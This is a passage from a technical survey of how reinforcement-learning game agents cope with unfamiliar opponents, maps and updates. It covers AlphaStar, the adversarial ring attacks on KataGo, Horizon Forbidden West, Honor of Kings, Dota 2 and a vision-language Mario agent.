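where a larger p concentrates more games on the hardest opponents. Suppose that p is 2 and that A beats three players 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. The weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so A plays 1%, 28% and 71% of these games against them. A rare strategy that beats A therefore gets a lot of attention, whereas with equal chances it would be one opponent among hundreds. Struggling agents use x(1 − x) instead, which favours opponents of about their own strength.

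Vinyals and colleagues compared several ways of choosing opponents in a smaller experiment with one map, one race and no exploiters:

| Opponents in training | Rating | Lowest win rate against any past version |
|---|---|---|
| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, favouring hard ones | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half current, half past, favouring hard ones | 1,540 | 71% |

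The agent trained by pure self-play earned a high rating but lost more often than it won against at least one of its predecessors. The half-and-half mixture prevented most of this forgetting without lowering the rating. Adding both kinds of exploiter then raised the rating to 1,824. By the researchers' formula, a lead of 284 points means winning about 67% of games.

The full league trained for 44 days and produced almost 900 players. The main agents improved steadily against a separate set of agents that followed 17 strategies and took no part in the league. On the public game server, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players. Human opponents are a demanding test of unfamiliar play, but not a completely new one, because the agents first learned from human games. The network trained only to imitate those games already outranked 84% of players.

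Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking also doesn't measure how AlphaStar would do against someone who could study it. In some of the games they released, top players beat it easily with uncommon strategies such as a cannon rush, an early attack with gun towers built near the opponent's base. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* later gave the exploiters specific goals to make them better at finding such weaknesses, and trained agents to model what their opponent is doing.

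A league also takes a lot of computing power. Each of AlphaStar's 12 training agents had 16,000 games running at once. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes a smaller version with one main agent and four exploiters. The agents kept improving, but the variety of strategies remained very limited.

### Choosing the opponent and the map together

An opponent may be hard to beat only on certain maps, and a league that picks opponents without considering the map can miss those pairings. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MAESTRO, a method that picks the opponent and map together. It looks for pairs on which the agent's regret, its shortfall from the best possible score, is highest.

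Suppose the agent's regret against opponent A is 0.5 on both of two maps, while against opponent B it is 0.1 on the first map and 0.8 on the second. Opponent A has the higher average regret, at 0.5 compared with 0.45, and the second map has a higher average than the first. Choosing the opponent and the map separately by average regret would therefore pair A with the second map, where regret is 0.5, even though the agent has the most to learn from B on that map, where regret is 0.8.

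MAESTRO finds such pairs by keeping a population of opponents and a separate list of maps for each. It estimates the agent's regret on new maps against a particular opponent and adds the maps with high regret to that opponent's list. Training then uses the pairs with the highest regret, and the maps become more complex as the agent improves.

*MAESTRO* (2023) reports that agents trained this way outperformed several strong alternatives in two two-player games, LaserTag, played in a grid of walls, and a car race. The tests included LaserTag levels designed by people and Formula 1 tracks that the agents hadn't trained on. Both games are much smaller than StarCraft. The method also has to estimate regret, and the estimates were poor in one of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes.

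### Unseen strategies in recent tests

In *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Byeon and colleagues (2026) built 63 enemy scripts for SMAX, a fast simulator of SMAC-style battles. The scripts differ in how the enemy moves, how it picks targets and whether it shoots. Combined with three starting distances between the armies, they make 189 configurations. Agents trained with QMIX or MAPPO against only the default script won nearly every battle against it, but their win rates fell sharply against other scripts.

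The researchers then trained teams on several configurations and tested them on others. The table gives win rates against familiar and unseen configurations, averaged over five kinds of battle:

| Configurations in training | MAPPO, familiar | MAPPO, unseen | LEICA, familiar | LEICA, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75.7% | 66.5% | 94.9% | 89.4% |
| 10 | 53.7% | 19.7% | 76.1% | 55.1% |
| 30 | 53.5% | 17.2% | 63.5% | 33.9% |

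LEICA, Kim and colleagues' own method, adds a reward to MAPPO. It separates quantities the team changes directly, such as its own positions, from those the enemy mostly controls, such as the enemy's positions. One network learns to predict the enemy's next moves, and LEICA uses it to identify which of the team's quantities affect those moves most. Each unit then earns extra reward for actions that affect those quantities more than its usual actions do. Later in training, the reward shifts towards quantities that matter for winning. In a version where the researchers separated the two groups of quantities by hand, removing the extra reward cut the win rate against unseen configurations from 56.5% to 28.1%, with 10 configurations in training.

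In CoinRun, training on more levels improved results on new levels. Here the win rates against unseen configurations fell as the training set grew, but the test sets also changed from row to row, so the drop doesn't show that variety does harm. The familiar and unseen configurations also differ in difficulty, because the enemy never shoots in 5 of the 30 training configurations but shoots in all 10 test ones. Even if MAPPO won every battle against the enemies that never shoot, it would still have won about 44% against the other familiar ones, far above its 17.2% against unseen ones.

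Li and colleagues replaced the scripts with learned opponents. One group of teams trained against an opponent that was learning at the same time. A second group trained against an opponent picked at random from eight fixed, already trained teams and the default script. Both groups usually beat teams that had trained only against the script, and the first group did slightly better than the second. The eight fixed teams came from the same algorithms as the teams in the test, so training against them may have prepared the second group for those particular styles of play. *SLICR* (2026) describes a similar extension of SMAC-Hard that uses frozen learned teams as the enemy.

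### What varied training costs

A team that trains against many opponents gets less practice against each. QMIX's average in SMAC-Hard rose from 38% to 58% when training lasted five times as long, so more practice recovers part of the loss. Kim and colleagues trained every team for 10 million steps regardless of how many configurations it had to learn, which probably contributed to the lower win rates against familiar opponents in the larger training sets.

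Training against varied opponents can make a team only slightly worse against a single opponent, and can even help. In Li and colleagues' battle of eight marines against eight, teams trained only against the default script ended up beating it every time, while teams trained against all nine opponents won slightly less often. In two battles where the enemy had an extra marine, the teams with varied training learned to beat the script sooner, although it was only one of their nine opponents.

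More practice can't remove the whole loss in performance if the opponents require different responses and the agent can't tell them apart, as with the high and low throwers in the rock-throwing game. Recognising the opponent would avoid that loss, but in StarCraft battles this has helped only a little so far. Kim and colleagues gave MAPPO an extra network to infer the enemy's script from what had already happened in the battle, and its average win rate rose from 61.0% to 64.4% against familiar configurations and from 34.5% to 40.1% against unseen ones.

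## Go: strong programs against unfamiliar play

Go allows a cleaner test of unfamiliar play than StarCraft. The rules and the board never change, so only the opponent's style can be new. The best Go programs are also far stronger than any human, so researchers can test whether that strength holds against any style, even one that loses to beginners.

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

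KataGo, the strongest public Go program when the research below began, learned by playing against itself. Its network takes the board as a grid of features and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo uses the network to search possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches, and with one visit it chooses a move from the network's output without looking ahead.

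### Training an opponent against one program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attackers, meaning opponents whose only purpose is to beat one particular program. The method works like this:

1. The attacker starts with random weights and a much smaller network than KataGo's, with 6 blocks of layers instead of 40.
2. It plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves, so it doesn't learn to imitate KataGo.
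3. When it looks ahead, it takes KataGo's likely replies from KataGo's own network. The researchers therefore have to be able to run that network, but they don't need its weights.
4. It first meets an early, weak version of KataGo. Once it wins often enough, it moves on to later versions, and then to the latest version with more and more search.

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo. It got KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead under the computer rules, then passed too, which ended the game. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, this attacker lost all 1,000 games.

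They trained a second attacker against the patched program, and it found a different weakness. These are its results against KataGo without the patch, with the attacker always using 600 visits:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo outplays every human when it uses more than 128 search visits per move. More search helps against unfamiliar play but isn't a practical defence, because ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion.

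Yet the attacker plays Go badly. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it. It played more than 2,300 games on a public server and ranked at about beginner level. KataGo therefore can't be losing because the attacker is a stronger player. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker, much as in rock-paper-scissors.

### A group that loops back on itself

The attacker first places a small group that looks lost. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, winning the game. For much of this time, KataGo could save the ring, for example by capturing the small group inside it. In most of these games, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed above 99% until late in the game, and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

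The researchers tested whether the loop causes the error by changing the colour of one stone. This broke the ring but left the score, the safety of the groups and the best next moves almost the same. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two boards very differently. David Wu, who created KataGo, suggests that the network passes information about liberties from stone to stone and can't detect when that information has gone all the way round. It would then count the same liberties several times and rate the ring as very safe. Wang and colleagues found a few parts of the network that respond strongly to loops, but this doesn't confirm Wu's explanation.

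Such rings are rare in normal play. The attacker falls far behind while setting the trap, so the plan makes sense only against an opponent that will miss it. In self-play, both sides use the same network, so if it rates rings as safe, neither side has much reason to attack one, and neither learns that the rating is wrong. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, rings are like the coin in CoinRun, where the right and wrong rules worked equally well in ordinary training levels.

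### Other programs, and a human attacker

Wang and colleagues also tested the attacker against two other very strong programs without training it against them. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These rates are low, but top professionals almost never beat such programs. The attacker was also at a disadvantage because it was still predicting KataGo's replies.

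A person could adapt the attacker's plan better than the attacker could. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, studied the attacker's games and then played without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start. Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero even when they used 100,000 visits. Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai, so the weakness is common to many programs, and the attacker's win rates of 3.5% and 6.1% understate it.

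### Three defences

The obvious remedy is adversarial training, which means training a program on attacks against it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested two forms of it and one change to the network:

- **Known bad positions.** In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a per cent.
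- **Repeated rounds.** The researchers retrained KataGo against an attacker, trained the attacker against the new KataGo, and so on for nine rounds. In the retraining, 18% of games were against the latest attacker and the rest were self-play.
- **A different network.** KataGo's convolutional filters each cover a small area, which might make it hard to recognise a large ring. The researchers trained a new program with a vision transformer, which cuts the board into small squares and lets the network combine information from any of them directly.

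The table shows how each program did against an older attacker and against a new one trained to beat it. The brackets give the program's visits per move. The last column gives the ratio of the total computing power behind the new attacker to that behind the program.

| Program | Older attacker's win rate | New attacker's win rate | Attacker's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 0% (32) | 47% (4,096) | 13% |
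| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% (4,096) | 75% (4,096) | 9% |
| After nine rounds | about 3% (300) | 59% (4,096) | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) | 467% |

Both forms of adversarial training worked against the attacks used in training but failed against new ones. Most of the new attacks still captured a ring, but with a different arrangement of stones inside it. A person could defend against them in much the same way as before, by capturing the inner stones to save the ring. The networks had evidently learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning the general rule.

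A different kind of new attack won 91% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 512 visits. It got KataGo to give up two stones for nothing, and a rule against repeating an earlier position then stopped KataGo from recapturing. After the developers added positions from this attack to KataGo's training, the attack's win rate fell to 0%.

The repeated rounds did make the program harder to beat. Tseng and colleagues trained a separate attacker that had never played against the versions from the earlier rounds. With about 5% of the program's computing power, it won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. But the attacker from the ninth round still won 42% at 65,536 visits. The retrained network was also somewhat weaker in ordinary play, losing 66% of its games against the original KataGo network, although both remained far stronger than any human.

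### What an attack costs and what a repair costs

Over the nine rounds, repairing KataGo by retraining it took 282 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), far less than the 5,114 needed to train the attackers. In the fourth round, the repair took 8 GPU-days and the next attack took 1,195.

This favours the defender less than it seems to. The defender has to find each attack and then fix the weakness it exploits, whereas an attacker needs only one attack that works. Attackers can also build on earlier attacks. An existing attacker beat the May 2024 network after another 293 GPU-days of training, less than 1% of the 41,511 GPU-days used to train that network.

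The figure for the vision transformer is 467% because the researchers had trained this program for only 563 GPU-days, much less than the original attacker. Adapting that attacker took another 409 GPU-days.

The transformer has the same weakness, so convolutional filters can't be the whole explanation. In one position on a small board, Black was winning, but the transformer program estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9% after 512 visits. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%, which was about right. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely remaining cause, though they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would cope. They also mention that ResTNet, a hybrid of the two designs, handled ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but was still vulnerable.

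The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* suggests that KataGo may have either one or two faults that more training could remove or a huge number that new attackers will keep finding. The results so far don't fully fit either possibility, because the same fault keeps coming back in new forms, while attacks of other kinds have been fewer and easier to stop with search or a fix.

### Newer networks and cheaper searches

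In April 2026, the KataGo project released a large new network, which it describes as very strong, and began using it for self-play. But strength in ordinary games is little evidence of resistance to attacks, and Tseng and colleagues tested no network later than May 2024. It is therefore unknown whether the 2026 networks still misjudge rings.

More efficient ways of finding weaknesses would help defenders most, since finding attacks took most of the resources used in the nine rounds. Samvelyan describes MADRID, which searches, without training an attacker, for game situations that an agent handles badly. But a bad situation matters less if the agent would never let an opponent reach it. Wang and colleagues built a board position by hand that Black can always win with a simple plan, yet KataGo lost 40% of games as Black when playing itself. They note that the position looks quite unlike a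 real game. An attacker that wins from an empty board shows that the weakness can arise in actual play.

### Distribution shift or worst case?

The attacks are behaviour shifts, but they differ from the new scripts in StarCraft in how the researchers chose the opponent. Let W(m) be a program's win rate against opponent m, and q(m) the share of its games that it plays against m. Then

average performance = sum over m of q(m) × W(m)

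worst case = the lowest W(m) for any m

Testing against a fixed set of new opponents estimates the average result for that set. Training an attacker is a search for a low W(m), and the worst case can be no higher than the lowest value found. For KataGo at 4,096 visits, that value was 2.7% before the retraining.

Strange play alone isn't enough to beat KataGo. Wang and colleagues tested simple programs that played at random, along the edge, in a spiral, or as a mirror image of KataGo's moves. The edge player won 45% of its games as White when KataGo didn't search, but none of the four did well once KataGo used at least four visits. The ring attack works because it leads to positions the network evaluates incorrectly, and finding the attack took a long search.

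The attack is therefore weak evidence of how KataGo will do against an ordinary new opponent. Suppose a program beats ordinary opponents 99% of the time and opponents who use the ring attack 3% of the time. It wins 98.9% of its games if one opponent in 1,000 uses the attack, and 89.4% if one in ten does. The average depends on how many people know the attack, and Pelrine's games show that a strong player can learn it from examples.

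Strong Go programs have mostly held up well against ordinary opponents. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for years, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before their work. The vision transformer played 1,000 ranked games on a public server and reached ninth place.

The transformer also played three games against professionals and lost one, to Ryan Li. Li chose a notoriously difficult opening called the Flying Dagger, and the program fell behind early and never caught up. KataGo once had the same weakness, which its developers fixed by adding positions from the opening to its training. The transformer's training didn't include those positions. Li agreed to avoid the opening in the next game, and the program won. So an ordinary opponent can also come across a gap in a program's training without searching for the worst case.

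Better average play does not guarantee better worst-case play. Tseng and colleagues tracked the vision transformer and a convolutional program during self-play, and both became more vulnerable to the original ring attacker as they grew stronger. One of KataGo's early, weak networks resisted the mature attack better than its successors did. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its habit of making unneeded defensive moves, some of which happened to save the group under attack. Both teams suggest training against a varied population of opponents, as in AlphaStar's league, but neither tested this in Go.

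## Horizon Forbidden West, Honor of Kings and Dota 2: unseen enemies, heroes and updates

Video game makers keep adding enemies, playable characters and rules, whereas the rules and pieces of Go stay the same. An agent may therefore have to deal with something that didn't exist in the version of the game it trained on.

In the adventure game Horizon Forbidden West, the player controls Aloy, a hunter who fights machines shaped like animals. In *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026) trained an agent at Sony to fight as Aloy, then tested it on machines it had never encountered.

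### Nineteen machines in training, three new ones in the test

The researchers mainly wanted an agent that fights in whatever style a user requests, such as with traps, hand to hand or with a particular weapon. Its reward is

r = r_task + sum over i of θ_i × r_i

where r_task rewards damage to the enemy and penalises Aloy's death, r_i rewards fighting in style i, and θ_i is how strongly the user wants that style. The agent receives the 18 values of θ as part of its input, so a single policy can learn all the styles.

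In each training fight, Aloy faces one machine, picked at random from 19 of the game's 43 types, at one of three mostly flat sites. The researchers left out machines that fly or live in water. Aloy starts with full health, six fully upgraded weapons, 40 traps and 14 healing berries. Training took about three days, with 100 workers collecting fights in parallel.

Aloy then faced three new machines, and pairs of two of the toughest familiar ones, in a zero-shot evaluation. For most styles, the style score is the share of Aloy's damage dealt in the requested way.

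| Enemy | Met in training | Win rate | Style score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Thunderjaw | Yes | 75% | 0.77 |
| One Specter Prime | Yes | 93% | 0.79 |
| Stormbird | No | 89% | 0.71 |
| Tremortusk | No | 88% | 0.76 |
| Dreadwing | No | 95% | 0.77 |
| Two Thunderjaws | Only one at a time | 23% | 0.69 |
| Two Specter Primes | Only one at a time | 33% | 0.74 |

The agent won most of its fights against all three new machines. It did best against the Dreadwing, which flies, although none of the 19 machines it trained on could fly.

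### What the agent observes

The agent reads data from the game engine and receives no images. Its input includes Aloy's health, stamina, supplies and weapons, along with the enemy's position, orientation and health. It also includes the type, health and position of each of the enemy's body parts. The agent receives a short history of recent steps and, if the game provides one, an ID number for the enemy's current attack. The researchers trained and tested the agent in a build of the game that doesn't render graphics.

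Repainting a Thunderjaw would leave this agent's input unchanged, so new artwork can't confuse it, just as it can't confuse Atari agents with object-centric inputs. The results therefore give no evidence of whether an agent could recognise an unfamiliar machine on the screen.

The input may also explain why the agent coped with new machines. It represents both a Dreadwing and a Thunderjaw as a set of parts, each with a distance and direction from Aloy, so a flying machine is represented as one that is higher up. Capobianco and colleagues used positions relative to Aloy to help the agent generalise, but they didn't train an agent without relative positions for comparison.

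The attack numbers are less likely to carry over to a new machine. Many attacks belong to only one type of machine, so a new machine's attacks may have numbers that never came up in training. The agent had some practice fighting without this information, because most training machines have at least one attack that the input shows only partly or not at all.

### Were the new machines easier?

The agent won more often against each of the three new machines than against the Thunderjaw, which it had trained on. Unfamiliarity may still have hurt its performance, because the Thunderjaw is one of the toughest machines in the training set and the new ones may have been easier to beat. Health in the training set ranges from 95 points for the Burrower to 8,500 for the Specter Prime, but the paper doesn't list it for the new machines.

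Averaged over the styles, the agent won about 95% of its fights against the 19 familiar machines. The new machines may have been harder or easier than the familiar ones on average. An agent trained on the Stormbird, like the Pong agent trained against the lazy enemy, would be a better comparison, but the researchers report none, so it is unclear how many of the losses were avoidable.

Some losses also come from following the requested style. The agent won 99.8% of its fights against familiar machines when no style was requested, but only 83% when asked to fight hand to hand. Small differences in the table deserve little weight, because a second tally in the paper's appendix implies win rates of about 67% against the Apex Thunderjaw and 85% against the Specter Prime.

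The results also don't show that training on 19 machines was what helped. To test that, the researchers would have to train other agents on, say, 3 or 10 machines and compare them on the same new enemies.

### Two enemies at once

A second Thunderjaw looks and fights like the first, so only the number of enemies changes. But adding a second machine of the same type lowered the win rate far more than introducing a new type did, by 52 percentage points for Thunderjaws and 60 for Specter Primes.

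Two enemies are harder to beat than one, even for a perfect player. Suppose Aloy fought the two machines one after the other, with health and supplies restored in between. Based on the single-enemy results, the expected win rate would be 0.75 × 0.75 = 56% against two Thunderjaws and 0.93 × 0.93 = 86% against two Specter Primes. The actual rates were 23% and 33%. Fighting both at once is harder than fighting them in turn, since Aloy has to dodge two sets of attacks and make the berries last for the whole fight. This added difficulty must explain part of the remaining drop, but nobody has measured how much. These fights never occur in the game, so there are no results from ordinary players to compare with.

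The agent's input may be another cause. The paper doesn't explain how the agent's observations represent the second machine. If the second machine has its own inputs, they were empty throughout training, like the unused plane for pigs in Amidar. If it has none, the agent has to fight one of the machines without information about it. Including some pairs of machines in training would be an obvious remedy, but the researchers didn't try it.

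The agent's style scores fell only slightly, so it still fought largely as requested while it lost. One of the Doom agents, by contrast, stopped playing altogether when its monster changed.

### Honor of Kings: a different hero on the other side

*Honor of Kings Arena* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested agents that had trained against only one enemy, whereas the Sony agent had trained against many. Honor of Kings is a mobile game in which each player controls a hero with its own skills and tries to destroy the crystal in the enemy's base. The researchers' version has one player on each side and 20 heroes, which makes 400 possible pairings. The agent again receives numbers instead of images.

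A PPO agent learned to play the hero Diaochan in Honor of Kings against a scripted opponent that played the same hero at about the level of a human beginner. The agent won 90% of its matches against this opponent. It then played 98 matches against each of the other heroes, and its win rate dropped sharply. It never beat two of them, Peiqinhu and Shangguanwaner. The paper shows most of the other results only as bar charts.

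Facing a new hero is a larger change than facing new scripts in StarCraft battles, where the enemy units stayed the same. A new hero has different skills, so the agent has to respond to attacks that its training opponent could not make. The game's developers also wrote a separate script for each hero.

The Sony agent may have done better because it trained against 19 enemies instead of one. That would fit the results from CoinRun, but the two games differ in too many other ways for the comparison to test this explanation.

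An agent can also adapt too closely to a learned opponent. In another experiment, Wei and colleagues trained agent A against the script, then trained agent B against a frozen copy of A. B won every match against A, but against the script it won only 81% of its matches, while A won 91%. B's results against the script also varied more, with a standard deviation of 25 points compared with 3 for A. The researchers conclude that B may have overfitted to A's weaknesses. AlphaStar's league reduces this problem by supplying many opponents.

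### A different hero under the agent's control

Next, the agent had to control other heroes while the opponent remained Diaochan, and its win rate again dropped sharply. Changing the player's character poses a different problem here than in KAGE-Bench, where a circle that turned into a skeleton still jumped when the agent pressed jump. In Honor of Kings, the first skill button does something different for each hero. The agent's input identifies the hero, but an agent that has only played Diaochan has had no chance to learn what the other heroes' buttons do.

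Training an agent to ignore the hero's identity would therefore be a mistake. The size of the drop also depended on the training hero. The researchers repeated the tests with agents trained on five different heroes, and those trained on Luna or Buzhihuowu coped better with new opponents. The Buzhihuowu agent was also the best at controlling other heroes. The paper doesn't explain why, but testing with only one training hero can evidently make transfer look better or worse than it usually is.

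### Training on five heroes, or combining five policies

Wei and colleagues tried two remedies, each using five heroes. In multi-task training, they trained one agent to play Diaochan against all five for the test with new opponents, and another to play all five against Diaochan for the test with new heroes to control.

The other remedy was policy distillation, which combines several trained policies into one:

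1. The researchers train a separate agent, called a teacher, for each of the five pairings.
2. A new agent, the student, plays all five pairings.
3. In the situations the student reaches, training moves its action probabilities towards those of the teacher for that pairing.

The student can learn from policies that have each mastered one pairing. In these tests, distillation and multi-task training improved on the agent trained on a single pairing by similar amounts. The paper reports in one passage that both methods helped in every test pairing, and in another that they helped in many.

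Some of this improvement comes from practice rather than generalisation. The win rate against Buzhihuowu rose to nearly 100%, for example, but Buzhihuowu was one of the five training heroes. The result still shows that a Diaochan player can beat Buzhihuowu almost every time, so any losses by the original agent in that matchup were avoidable. The zero win rates against Peiqinhu and Shangguanwaner are harder to interpret, because neither hero was in the training set and the researchers report no Diaochan agent trained against them.

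An earlier system for the full game combined both remedies. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025), the system's developers first trained policies on fixed line-ups of heroes, then distilled several of these policies into one, and finally trained that policy on random line-ups. The resulting agent could play 40 heroes. The 113 heroes counted in the review would allow about 1.56 × 10^16 line-ups, so even an agent that had practised every hero would constantly meet new combinations.

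Learning from recorded matches hasn't solved the problem so far. In *Hokoff*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2024) released Honor of Kings data in which one or both sides used randomly chosen heroes. They trained agents on fixed sets of recordings, without any play during training, and found that the existing algorithms they tested generalised poorly.

### Dota 2: unfamiliar players

Dota 2 is a similar game for two teams of five. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which trained by self-play for ten months and beat the world champions, team OG, in April 2019. At each step it received about 16,000 numbers describing the game rather than the screen image. It could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

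In training, the agent played 80% of its games against itself and 20% against earlier versions. The researchers also randomised the heroes in each team, the items they bought, and starting values such as their armour and speed, to prepare the agent for a wide range of human strategies.

The researchers then let the public play against the agent for four days to see whether unusual tactics could beat it. The agent won 99.4% of 7,257 games. This counts as wins the 3,140 games that people abandoned, sometimes before play had properly begun. Without those games, the win rate is still 99.0%. This is good evidence that the agent could handle unfamiliar human players, but four days of public games are a weaker test than the long searches for weaknesses in KataGo.

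However, the heroes in those games were all familiar. In a separate experiment, Berner and colleagues found that early training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17. They measured progress in games with five heroes that every agent had practised, so the experiment didn't test how an agent would play a hero it had never used.

### Altering a network to fit an update

Dota 2's publisher regularly changes the game. While OpenAI Five was training, versions 7.19, 7.20 and 7.21 added items and abilities, and 7.20 also changed the map. The agent had to play the latest version to compete with people, but restarting training from scratch would have taken months. The researchers instead altered the existing network and continued training it, a process they call surgery.

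Suppose an update adds an item, and the agent needs a new input for it. The new input needs weights in the network's first layer. Random weights would disturb everything the later layers had learned, so the researchers set them to zero. Before the update, one unit might compute

y = 0.5 × x₁ − 1 × x₂

so that y = 1 when x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 1. With a new input x₃, it computes

y = 0.5 × x₁ − 1 × x₂ + 0 × x₃

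and y is still 1, whatever x₃ is. Training can then move the third weight away from zero if the new information turns out to be useful. If E turns a game state s into the old inputs and Ê turns it into the new ones, the aim is

π_new(Ê(s)) = π_old(E(s)) for every state s

so the altered network starts out choosing actions with exactly the same probabilities as before.

Adding units inside the network works in a similar way. The new units get random incoming weights, so that they don't all learn the same thing, and outgoing weights of zero, so that they don't affect the next layer at first. The researchers couldn't do this when they doubled the size of the network's memory, because the memory's units feed back into one another, so they used random weights small enough not to lower the agent's skill noticeably.

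Surgery can preserve the agent's choices, but those choices may not suit new rules. The researchers found that the old policy usually played new game versions well enough to adapt smoothly once training continued. Where they could, they introduced a change gradually, raising the share of training games that included it from none to all. If the agent's rating fell on the way, they went back and increased the share more slowly.

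The Dota 2 agent adapted to new versions of the game by training on them, so its results don't show that its policy was invariant to updates. Berner and colleagues don't report how the old policy scored in a new version before it trained there, so the size of its generalisation gap is unknown. The agent switched to version 7.21d only eight days before it beat OG, but it trained on that version during those days.

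### The cost of carrying a network over

After the match, the researchers trained a new agent, Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game. Training took two months and about a fifth of the computing power used for OpenAI Five. Rerun won more than 98% of its games against OpenAI Five, which had stopped improving at a lower level.

One possible reason is that habits from earlier versions persisted, as early preferences did in Brown and Young's maze agents. But Rerun also benefited from ten months of lessons about training settings and network design, so its lead can't be attributed to avoiding surgery alone. The researchers estimate that restarting after every major change would have stretched the project from 10 months to 40, although they would probably have made fewer changes.

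### Updates in current games

Updates are still a problem for trained agents. The developer of the card game Balatro has changed its scoring and the rarity of certain cards. *Reinforcement Learning for the Game of Balatro* (2026) warns of "version drift", in which an agent trained in a simulator of an old version learns strategies that fail in the current game. The project's solution was a new simulator that matches the current rules.

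*Fly, Fail, Fix* (2025) reports that in preliminary experiments, even slight changes to gravity or jump force often ruined an agent's performance, although people could still play the resulting games. Changing these rules alters what an action does, so an agent that responds exactly as before may jump too far.

Game companies therefore try to make retraining faster. Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy to position the goalkeeper in the football game EA SPORTS FC 25. They cut a full training run from up to four days to about 12 hours, so developers can retrain the goalkeeper overnight. If players find a reliable way to score against it, the researchers can fix the weakness in two to four hours by training on the relevant situations and reusing data from earlier runs.

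Each round of corrective fine-tuning increases the risk of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Sestini and colleagues recommend splitting a character's behaviour into several small policies, so that a patch may require retraining only one of them. They don't report how much forgetting this prevents.

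## Super Mario and other games: agents built on pretrained vision-language models

Most of the agents so far learned to see by playing, so they learned what monsters, coins or paddles look like from one game's artwork. A vision-language model is a neural network that takes in images and text and writes text. Its developers pretrain it on huge collections of pictures and writing before it plays any game, so it has probably processed many different drawings of skeletons, keys and turtles. It might therefore recognise a redrawn enemy that a pixel policy trained on one drawing would miss. Pretrained vision helped Doom agents cope with new wall textures, but it only supplied input to a policy that learned from scratch. In most of the agents below, the pretrained model itself chooses which buttons to press.

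### From a screenshot to a button press

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Odysseus*, turned Qwen3-VL-8B, a fairly small open model, into a player of Super Mario Land, a platform game for the Game Boy. Each turn works like this:

1. The program enlarges the current screen from 160 by 144 pixels to 1,280 by 1,152, which is closer to the image sizes in the model's pretraining.
2. The model receives this image and a written prompt that explains the aim of the game, the buttons and the format of the answer. It gets no earlier frames.
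3. It writes a description of the screen, then some reasoning, then a list of one or two buttons, such as jump and right.
4. The program presses those buttons for 5 frames, or for 15 if the list includes jump.

Qwen could play this way without further training, but badly. It sometimes confused Mario with the enemies or misjudged where they stood, probably because its pretraining data contained few scenes like these. Shi and colleagues therefore took about 5,000 frames from two walkthrough videos, had a stronger model describe each frame, reason about it and choose buttons, and trained Qwen to imitate the answers. This stage, called supervised fine-tuning, was meant to teach Qwen what the game looks like, since the stronger model didn't always choose good buttons.

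Reinforcement learning then improved the choice of buttons. The reward for each turn was the distance Mario moved forward. The researchers used PPO with a small convolutional network as the critic, and computed the advantage of each turn, before rescaling, as

A = max(0, R − V)

where R is the discounted reward collected from that turn onwards and V is what the critic expected. If the critic expected 40 and the agent collected 65, the advantage is 25 and PPO makes that answer more probable. If the agent collected only 30, the advantage counts as 0 instead of −10, because penalising bad turns made training less stable.

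Runs on easy levels last longer and would otherwise dominate the training data, so the program chose each level with a probability inversely proportional to its average run length. If runs average 200 turns on an easy level and 50 on a hard one, the program chooses the hard level four times as often, and both contribute about the same number of turns.

### From five levels to another Mario game

The reinforcement learning used the first five levels of Super Mario Land. These are the average distances on those levels, measured by Mario's position in the game's memory:

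| Model | Average distance | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 270 | 12% |
| Qwen, supervised fine-tuning only | 262 | 11% |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning only | 1,355 | 59% |
| Odysseus (both stages) | 1,512 | 65% |
| GPT-5.4, not trained by the researchers | 310 | 13% |
| GLM-4.6V, not trained by the researchers | 513 | 22% |

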